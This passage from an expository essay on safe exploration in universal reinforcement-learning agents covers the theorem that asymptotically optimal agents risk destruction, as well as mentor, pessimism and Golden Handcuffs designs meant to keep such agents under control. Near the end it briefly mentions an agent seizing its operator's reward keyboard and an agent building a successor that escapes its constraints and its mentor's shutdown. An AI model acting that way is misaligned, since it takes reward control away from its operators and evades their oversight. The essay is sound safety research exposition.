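Under this assumption, the agent's value doesn't keep returning arbitrarily close to the maximum, though the agent can still receive single rewards of 1 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, a world whose best job pays 1 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth satisfies the assumption, because the value there never exceeds about 0.94. If designers gave an agent near-maximal reward forever and the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy.

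Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. Its name comes from applying it to the event "the agent gets destroyed".

Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. Their proof works whether it means that all later rewards are 0, that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions, or that a particular person, shown the history, would probably say that the agent had been destroyed. An agent that has arranged for a copy of itself to run on another machine might count as destroyed under the first definition but not the third.

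An agent is "incapacitated" if it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. A chess program would lose nothing by this, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose the means of destroying itself only by losing much else. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

The technical condition is somewhat broader than the word suggests. Suppose engineers reinforce the floor after every visit, so that the risk of falling is 1% on the first visit and halves each time. The total risk over all visits is then below 2%. The risk per visit eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so falling counts as inaccessible, even though the robot still moves freely and could fall on any visit. If a world becomes safer fast enough, an agent can therefore avoid both destruction and incapacity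 in the ordinary sense.

### Why the agent tries everything

The main step in the proof is a "Try Everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs forever, then for any computable plan and any number of steps $m$, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the robot goes right exactly twice and then stays left forever. Let $\nu$ be an environment that matches the true one until the third visit to the right corridor and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The robot never makes a third visit, so it receives the same percepts in $\nu$ as in the true environment, and its value stays below 1 by some margin. But the best value in $\nu$ is 1 every morning, because going right once more would bring the maximum reward forever. The robot's value in $\nu$ therefore never converges to the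 best value, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of visits, so the robot must go right infinitely often, or until it can no longer return to the fork.

The argument extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the plan is to go right and then open a hatch, the robot goes right infinitely often. If it completed the plan only twice, then each time it went right after that, it would be one action away from a third completion. An environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the third completion then leads to the same contradiction.

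This argument doesn't depend on what the robot believes. There may be no evidence that a third visit leads to heaven, but $\nu$ is computable, and the standard requires success in every computable environment.

Each separate attempt at a dangerous plan multiplies the chance of having escaped so far by at most $1-\varepsilon$. With a risk of 1% per visit, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 visits and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

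The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and it can be very late. With the same 1% risk per attempt, a robot that goes right at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ has about an 87% chance of surviving a million steps and about a 10% chance of surviving $10^{100}$. So the theorem alone doesn't show that a real machine with a limited working life would come to harm. Whether it would depends on how often it explores and how dangerous each attempt is.

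For a weakly optimal agent, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly accessible" means that the dangerous opportunity takes up a positive share of all time steps. If the robot reached the fork only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it could refuse to go right every time and still be weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all satisfy the lemma even when a heaven is accessible. They class Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although its proven guarantee is optimality in mean.

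### A standard that ignores the fall

After the fall, the agent meets the standard perfectly, because the shortfall counts only the reward still attainable from the bottom of the shaft. Two robots at the corridors illustrate how odd this is. One always goes left, while the other eventually tries the right corridor and returns there if the reward is higher.

| Robot | Right corridor is safe and pays 1 | Right corridor hides a shaft |
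|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0.5 a day, shortfall of 0.5 forever | 0.5 a day, no shortfall |
| Eventually goes right | 1 a day in the end, no lasting shortfall | 0 a day after the fall, no shortfall |

Only the second robot is asymptotically optimal in both worlds. By that standard, the two robots do equally well in the world with the shaft, although the second has lost everything there. If the safe world has probability 0.1, the first robot earns an average of 0.5 a day in the long run and the second earns 0.1.

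Leike makes the same objection. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them all, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with this summary: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." Performance over any finite period also doesn't count, so an agent can be lazy or clumsy for the first million years and still meet the standard. Leike nevertheless considers asymptotic optimality the only notion of optimality for the general problem that is neither trivial nor dependent on a prior. Every policy is Pareto optimal, the Legg-Hutter score depends on the choice of universal machine, and no agent can keep its regret low in every environment.

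### When mistakes can be undone

Regret, unlike the shortfall, includes the loss from the fall, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step. The regret $R_m$ over $m$ steps is sublinear if $R_m/m$ goes to zero. No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in general environments. For example, in the earlier pair of worlds with swapped corridors, where the first choice is final, every agent has a regret of $m$ in one of the two.

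Leike therefore adds a condition on the environment. It is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first term is the best value attainable after the optimal policy $\pi^*_\mu$ has acted for $t-1$ steps. The second is the best value attainable after another policy $\pi$ has acted for those steps, and the condition must hold even for the worst such policy. The condition therefore requires that even a past full of mistakes matter less and less over time.

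Whether an environment meets this condition depends on the discounting. If the shaft has a ladder that takes 50 days to climb, a robot at the bottom with $\gamma=0.9$ loses 99.5% of its future value during the climb. The loss is the same whenever the climb starts, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike gives the weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ as an example of a discount function whose horizon grows, but more slowly than time. With these weights, the robot loses about 89% of its future value if it starts climbing at step 100, 22% at step 10,000 and 2.5% at step 1,000,000.

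In a recoverable environment, as the previous section mentioned, an agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret if its horizon grows more slowly than time. Leike's proof compares the agent with any rival policy. Recoverability means that the agent's own history leaves it almost as much attainable value as the rival's history would, and optimality in mean means that the agent obtains almost all of it. From some step $t_0$ on, the rival's expected future rewards therefore exceed the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$ in discounted terms. A lemma turns this into a bound on the undiscounted loss, which in slightly simplified form, per step, is

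$$\frac{R_m}{m}\le\varepsilon+\frac{t_0+c\,H_m(\varepsilon)}{m},\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $t_0=1{,}000$ and the weights from the ladder example, the horizon at step 1,000,000 is about 9,200 steps. The bound is about 0.02 per step, or 20,400 in total. After 100 million steps it is about 0.011 per step, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers it further. But with weights $1/(k(k+1))$, $H_m(0.01)$ is $99m$ and the bound is useless. An agent with such a horizon may repeatedly spend a constant fraction of it exploring, so that its losses grow in proportion to time.

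Sublinear regret doesn't imply optimality in mean. For example, the agent that plays the bad slot machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret but isn't optimal in mean. Without recoverability, even a policy that is optimal from the start can have linear regret, because discounting gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward of 1 today followed by 0.2 a day forever is worth 0.6, which beats 0.5 a day forever. The optimal discounted policy takes the first option, and from the second day on it earns 0.3 a day less than it could have.

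Much of reinforcement learning assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which removes the dilemma in a similar way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter think this assumption may have led the field astray. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse under another kind, but one designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one isn't, because that assumption rules out catastrophes.

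### The case for stopping

One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. Nobody would call this a failure of reasoning, and one can defend the Bayesian agent in the same way:

1. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to choose by its beliefs, because it has nothing else to go by.
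2. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under those beliefs, with the value of any information already counted.
3. If that policy declines a test, every plan that includes the test therefore has a lower expected reward, or at best the same.
4. If the agent then does badly in the true environment, it reasoned correctly from its beliefs. Any fault lies in the prior that it started with.

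Cohen, Catt and Hutter accept much of this. In view of their theorem, they find it reasonable that AIXI may at some point judge further exploration not worth the risk, and they give an example with no danger in it at all. An agent with $\gamma=0.9$ has a safe action that always pays 1/2. A second action pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second action never pays, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i=0,1,2,\dots$

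At step 0, the second action already pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent explores. Now suppose it tries at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455,$$

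which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. In fact, by the same calculation, a failed try at any step from 8 on is already the last.

If the action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent loses half of the attainable reward from then on. But it assigned all such worlds a total probability of less than 1%, and continued testing would have reduced its reward in the rest. A person with the same beliefs and discounting would advise it to stop testing.

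Genewein and colleagues similarly say that AIXI settles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation implicitly. It explores while it is uncertain and expects the information to bring more reward later, and it "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough. It gets no bonus for novelty itself. They also note that exploring too little or too much can be suboptimal.

That description fits the agent in the example, which stops when it is 99% sure. It doesn't fit the robot that avoids the right corridor because there might be a shaft, since that robot never begins to explore and stays just as uncertain about the corridor. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't explore when the expected gain from the next test is too low, either because it is already nearly certain or because the test might do too much harm.

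### Which prior is at fault?

The weak point in the defence is its last premise, that the prior is to blame, because the theory doesn't single out a prior the agent should have had instead. For every computable policy that keeps earning some reward, there is a universal prior under which following that policy is Bayes-optimal. So the fact that an agent's caution is Bayes-optimal doesn't show that it is sensible without a separate argument for the prior.

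The agent can't do this checking itself. Its forecasts for its own policy come true, so it can't tell a groundless fear from a sound one, and the same rule makes it act on both. In a 2015 online debate about the dogmatic prior, one participant compared such an agent to a person who never experiments with suicide but also never questions a belief protected by a frightening taboo.

Premises 1 to 3 still hold despite these objections, and they show that the agent made no avoidable error. But the designer chooses the prior and may know things that the agent doesn't, so the defence doesn't show that the designer built a good agent.

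Genewein and colleagues concede part of the problem when they write that the choice of universal machine, often treated as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from the sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. For exploration, the important question is whose actions produced the data. Records of other robots that entered right-hand corridors could correct the robot's belief that those corridors are dangerous, but no number of records from left-hand corridors would change it.

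### A better prior, forced learning or a minimum rate

Some participants in the 2015 debate wanted to keep the Bayes-optimal agent and give it a better prior. They argued that hell is probable under the dogmatic prior only because someone designed the prior that way, and that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would presumably not have this problem. Others shared this intuition but pointed out that it hadn't been proved. Ignoring all probabilities below a threshold such as one in a billion, as was also suggested, doesn't help because the dogmatic prior gives its hell a very high probability.

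Another proposal was a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls to make it try actions it would have avoided. This works well against the dogmatic prior, because a single forced departure from the policy frees the agent. The objection was that the operator can't know when the agent has learned enough. For example, a prior might give a large weight to a world just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator would run that test during training, so the belief would survive, and the agent might act on it afterwards.

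An agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced, while one with a bad prior may keep a disastrous belief through any feasible amount of training. Forced exploration would be most useful for a prior that becomes good after a known amount of it, but the critic knew of no proposal for such a prior. The defender replied that even an agent with the right prior would need a learning phase, because a real machine can't immediately work out everything its prior implies. Until it has done so, it in effect acts on a different prior.

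The third idea was to set a minimum rate of exploration. An agent that explores everything learns the truth if it survives, but it almost certainly won't survive. The dogmatic agent may survive a long time but learns nothing about the alternatives to its policy. A rate somewhere between these extremes might give good results for most ordinary priors.

The reply was that the right amount of exploration depends on what is probably true. Suppose two physical theories fit all the evidence, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory is correct. If a successful experiment would raise the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.6, it is worth running only if the first theory has a probability below 1/6. An exploration rate fixed in advance can't take that probability into account, and it can't make an agent bold after some observations and careful after others,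 as a prior can.

Results in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper suggest another difficulty with the same proposal. An exploration rate of $1/t$ is too low for some environments. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will take it by chance only about once in its whole life, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that explored at a constant rate would take every recurring opportunity but also meet every recurring danger. If the robot goes right on 1% of days and the floor gives way on 1% of visits, its chance of surviving 10,000 days is about 37%.

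### Exploring where mistakes are cheap

In an online discussion of Cohen, Catt and Hutter's work, one reader asked why they didn't simply recommend Bayes-optimality. A co-author agreed that a Bayes-optimal agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one. But he saw no guarantee that it would strike the right balance, so he favoured help from a mentor.

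Another reader doubted that the theorem matters in practice, because it concerns agents that must succeed in every computable world, including worlds whose laws of physics change tomorrow. The reader argued that a person who knows the laws won't change can do well without testing everything. The co-author answered that one can only be fairly sure they won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The theorem does depend on the requirement to succeed in every computable world. An agent that is allowed to rule out the heaven behind the third visit has no reason to make that visit, but it then gives up the guarantee for all computable worlds.

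Another suggestion was to explore only where the agent is unsure of the reward but confident that no lasting harm can follow. People do this when they try a new dish, unsure whether they will like it but confident that it won't poison them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter list related methods in their survey of safe exploration, such as taking only actions after which the agent can probably return to the present state.

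This rule would let the robot look into a corridor that might be empty, but not into one that might hide a shaft. It avoids much needless danger, but it depends on the agent's model to predict which mistakes are reversible. The rule keeps the robot in the left corridor forever if it wrongly believes there is a shaft, and lets it walk into a real one if it wrongly believes the floor is sound.

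## Can a mentor supply the missing exploration?

An agent that can't tell which tests are safe can leave them to someone it trusts. In the designs below, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, which can be a person or another program. The mentor picks the action, and the agent learns from the percept that follows. Most of these designs also lower the standard of success. The agent no longer has to approach the best attainable value, only the value of the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

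$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1}.$$

An agent can meet this standard without trying everything, so the theorem on destruction or incapacitation does not apply to it. It could do so by asking the mentor at every step, but then it would never do better than the mentor and would take up all of the mentor's time. Designers therefore also want the probability of asking to fall to zero.

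The mentor has to act safely but doesn't have to recognise danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that a person may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complex and unfamiliar, and might not notice the danger if the agent began it. They prefer a veto to their own design when a supervisor can spot risky actions as they arise, because a veto interferes less with the agent.

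### Asking in order to learn

Their agent, Mentee, asks for help when it expects to learn from it. It starts with a prior over environments and a separate prior over the policies that the mentor might be following. Let $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ be the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. Mentee hands over control with probability

$$\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\},$$

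where $\eta$ is a constant. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The rule resembles Inq's, except that the mentor's policy replaces the most informative expedition.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.9 to the shaft, and thinks the mentor is equally likely to always go left or always go right. Watching the mentor for one day would reveal the mentor's policy, which provides 0.69 nats of information. The mentor also has a 50% chance of going right and revealing what is in the right corridor, which adds 0.16 nats on average. With $\eta=1$, the robot has at least a 43% chance of asking for help on the first day. If the mentor goes right and receives a reward of 1, the robot goes right on its own from then on.

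Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that Mentee's probability of asking goes to zero and that, in the limit, its value is at least as high as the mentor's. Like Inq, Mentee has only a finite amount to learn. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach, Mentee accurately predicts what the mentor's policy would earn and would follow that policy if its own were worse. The proof assumes a bounded horizon and requires both priors to give positive weight to the truth.

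Mentee was tested in a 10 × 10 maze where each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison with them favours Mentee because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were, but its lead over the mentor shows that a weak mentor can be enough.

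The mentee's own actions can still be fatal. If the robot gives the shaft a probability of only 0.4, going right seems to be worth 0.6, so it may walk into a real shaft without asking the mentor. The performance guarantee still holds after the fall, because the mentor would also earn nothing at the bottom of the shaft. Cohen, Catt and Hutter acknowledge that they guarantee safe exploration but not overall safety.

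### Assuming the worst among plausible worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own actions safe as well. Their agent ranks environments by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their total weight exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value in this set. Suppose the robot gives the safe world probability 0.96 and the shaft 0.04. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers only the safe world and goes right. With $\beta=0.97$, it considers both worlds and stays left, because going right is worth 0 in the world with the shaft.

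Pessimism alone would make exploration failure worse, so this agent needs a mentor even more than AIXI does. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it draws an environment and a possible mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates that policy's value in that environment. It asks the mentor when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when its own worst-case value is 0.

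With the same two possible mentors and $\beta=0.95$, the robot that assigns probability 0.9 to the shaft has a 0.05 chance each day of drawing both the safe world and the mentor who goes right. When it does, the gap between 1 and its worst-case value of 0.5 exceeds a random number between 0 and 2 a quarter of the time. The robot therefore first asks after 80 days on average.

With geometric discounting, the agent's value at least approaches the mentor's, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's hypotheses, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive level. They also prove a safety result about any event $E$ that a program can recognise within suitable limits on time and memory. With probability at least

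$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor may. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant $c_E$ compares that weight with the weight of an environment $\mu_E$, which behaves like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards.

Until $E$ happens, experience can't shift the odds between $\mu$ and $\mu_E$, just as it can't refute the hell in a dogmatic prior while the agent obeys. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the set of worlds the agent considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another action or asks the mentor, even if the designers never thought of $E$.

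The required pessimism can be extreme. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true environment gains weight. If its weight reaches 0.5, the required $\beta$ falls to 0.999995.

Cohen and Hutter prove that even a very pessimistic agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. For every $\beta$ below 1, the agent chooses heads on more than half of all steps in the long run. For more complex worlds, Cohen and Hutter can only argue informally. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people wherever people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they hesitantly guess that this happens very often.

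Cohen and Hutter also give an example in which refusing to run a test seems desirable. Suppose an operator types in the agent's rewards at a keyboard, and the agent may be unsure whether its reward depends on the operator's satisfaction or only on the number typed. A Bayes-optimal agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out. If the pessimistic agent considers both hypotheses, it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because under the worse one the operator's dissatisfaction would lower its reward. They offer this example as motivation, not proof.

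### An advisor who sometimes acts optimally

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) keeps the more ambitious standard, which compares the agent with the best possible policy from the first step. This requires a better mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take an optimal action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$.

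Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves in it, so the advisor's choice is evidence about the world even before the agent sees the result. No agent could do well alone in the earlier pair of worlds with swapped corridors, but an agent with such an advisor asks once, sees which corridor the advisor picks, and then knows which world it is in.

The algorithm is a variant of Thompson sampling with periods of fixed length. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If so, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor. The agent permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise it could never take a calculated risk.

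Suppose the robot considers the shaft and the safe corridor equally likely, and the advisor would go right 20% of the time if the corridor is safe and never if it isn't. Whenever the robot draws the safe world, it wants to go right, but it delegates the move because the advisor would never go right if there were a shaft. A single right turn by the advisor rules out the shaft. After 21 left turns, the safe world's probability drops below 0.01, and the robot discards it if that is the threshold. If the corridor is in fact safe, the probability of this mistake is just under 1%.

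Kosoy proves that the regret per step, weighted by the discounting, is at most proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. The number of delegations grows roughly like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the agent look 10,000 times further ahead therefore divides the regret bound by 10 and multiplies the number of delegations by about 10.

These bounds cover only Markov decision processes with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so as it stands it can't extend to AIXI's infinite class. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters in advance for one particular $\gamma$. Cohen, Catt and Hutter add that an agent that never returns to a state can't rely on what the mentor did there.

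### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to very general environments. Its agent maximises ordinary expected value. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, which never occurs. Since the agent learns from experience to expect rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose.

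Let $L=99$, and suppose the left corridor always yields 0.5. The right corridor yields −99 forever with probability $p$ and 1 forever otherwise. The expected reward for going right is $1-100p$, so the robot goes right only if $p$ is below 0.005. If the worst possible reward were 0, it would go right for any $p$ below 0.5. The designers have deliberately made the highest risk of disaster the robot will accept a hundred times lower.

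One or more mentors take over in two situations:

1. If even the best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.
2. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and hands over control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

The first rule is for safety and the second is for learning. The robot at the corridors doesn't trigger the first rule, because staying left is still worth 0.5. It would if every available plan carried a serious risk. With $L=99$, a 2% chance of getting −99 forever is enough to trigger it, even if the reward would otherwise be 1 at every step. Under the second rule with $\gamma=0.9$, the chance of a random handover to the mentor is 10% at step 1,000, and the handover lasts about 12 steps. At step 1,000,000, the chance is 1% and the handover lasts about 23 steps.

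### What the random handovers achieve

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor. Let $D_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's at step $t$, or 0 if the agent is ahead. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t^2\Big]\le c\,T^{2/3}\ln T$$

for $T\ge 2$ and some constant $c$. The comparison covers every mentor whom the agent picks with at least a fixed probability. The average of $D_t^2$ therefore goes to zero, and large shortfalls become rare. Ebtekar and Cohen call this sublinear regret, but they measure each $D_t$ from the agent's own history, so irreversible losses don't count.

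The exponent 1/3 balances two sources of loss. If the probability of a handover were $t^{-a}$, the number of steps on which the mentors act would grow roughly like $T^{1-a}$. The agent's errors in valuing the mentors' policies would add a term that grows like $T^{2a}$. The two grow at the same rate when $a=1/3$.

The result holds for any prior that gives positive weight to the true environment, provided actual rewards are never negative. The mentors can therefore correct an unfounded fear such as the robot's if at least one of them goes right. But the constant $c$ can be very large. With a single mentor, $L=99$, $\gamma=0.9$ and a prior weight of 0.01 for the true environment, the full bound becomes informative only after about $10^{16}$ steps. The agent may learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

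### How slowly confidence grows

To act on its own, the agent has to become confident that $-L$ isn't coming. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that under a Solomonoff prior, confidence that all future rewards will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. A short program can behave normally for an enormous time, during which no percept counts against it, and then give $-L$ forever. For example, it can wait until some other program halts, and no computable function of a halting program's length bounds its running time.

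Confidence about the near future grows much faster. Take the probability that the agent gives, at each step, to a negative or missing reward $s$ steps later, and add these probabilities up over its whole life. The expected total is at most $s\ln(1/w(\mu))$. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $s=10$, that is about 46, so the average over the first 10,000 steps is below 0.5%. Discounting makes the near future matter most, so the expected number of safety handovers is finite:

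$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

For $L=99$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $w(\mu)=0.01$, this bound is about 4,560 steps.

### Aversion to novelty as a safety device

The safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant $C$ such that if

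$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never causes $E$ on its own before a mentor has caused it.

To see why, take any program that has predicted the percepts correctly so far, and combine it with a second program that switches the reward to $-L$ forever when $E$ first happens. The combination needs only about $K(E)$ extra bits, so it keeps a share of roughly $2^{-K(E)}$ of the agent's belief, and no experience without $E$ can reduce that share. If $L$ is large enough, this possibility alone lowers the value of causing $E$ to −1 or below. A dogmatic prior attaches a penalty to every departure from one chosen policy, whereas here the penalty attaches to every simple event that has never happened.

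The aversion fades once mentors have repeatedly caused the event. The agent can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ itself only if $n\log_2^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L\cdot2^{-K(E)-C}$. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, mentors must cause the first 36 occurrences. If a mentor causes a simple catastrophe, the agent immediately yields control, and a mentor can then shut the agent down.

Ebtekar and Cohen consider this design simpler than Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, whose performance guarantee gave no rate of learning and covered only one mentor. The new safety bound also doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment.

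### When the mentor is not good enough

Suppose the right corridor is safe but the mentor always goes left. A Mentee that fears the shaft learns the mentor's habit, almost stops asking, and earns 0.5 a day. So do the pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents. All three earn as much as the mentor but 0.5 a day less than the best policy, so they satisfy their guarantees while remaining stuck. Mentee would go right by itself if it thought the corridor was probably safe, but the other two need much stronger evidence. Kosoy's theorem assumes the advisor does not behave this way, and an agent that wrongly relies on that assumption will take the advisor's left turns as evidence of a shaft.

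A second, more adventurous mentor could help the Golden Handcuffs agent, but each mentor also extends what the agent may do, because the agent's safety result protects only against events that every mentor avoids. If the agent picks the new mentor a tenth of the time, the largest term in the bound for matching that mentor becomes 100 times larger.

All of these designs fail if the mentor is unsafe. The random handovers never stop, so if each carries a fixed risk of disaster, disaster is eventually certain. With $\gamma=0.9$, the agent starts about 11,000 handovers in its first million steps. If each carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, the agent's chance of surviving them all is about a third. Ebtekar and Cohen add that a mentor has to continue from wherever other policies have left off, so it may not know how to escape a danger it would never have entered itself, such as a ledge.

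The agent may also have to hand control to a mentor often. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on random handovers allows them to take up 35% of the first million steps and about 5% of the first billion. Safety handovers may take up more, because the bound on their number grows in proportion to $L$, which doubles with every extra bit needed to describe the event. If $K(E)+C$ is 100, $L$ has to be about $10^{30}$, and the bound then allows a mentor to be in control for the agent's whole working life. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to show whether performance and safety can be balanced well enough for real tasks.

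The agent also isn't computable. Limiting the protection to events that a program can recognise quickly would make it computable, but still very slow. Its creators hope that neural networks approximate Solomonoff's method well enough for engineers to adapt the design.

The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If success at a task would be a simple event that no mentor can bring about, the safety result rules out that success too. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable mentors, if formal verification can show they are safe.

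Finally, the agent might build a successor that doesn't have the same constraints. A mentor could still take over the original agent, but might be unable to stop the successor.
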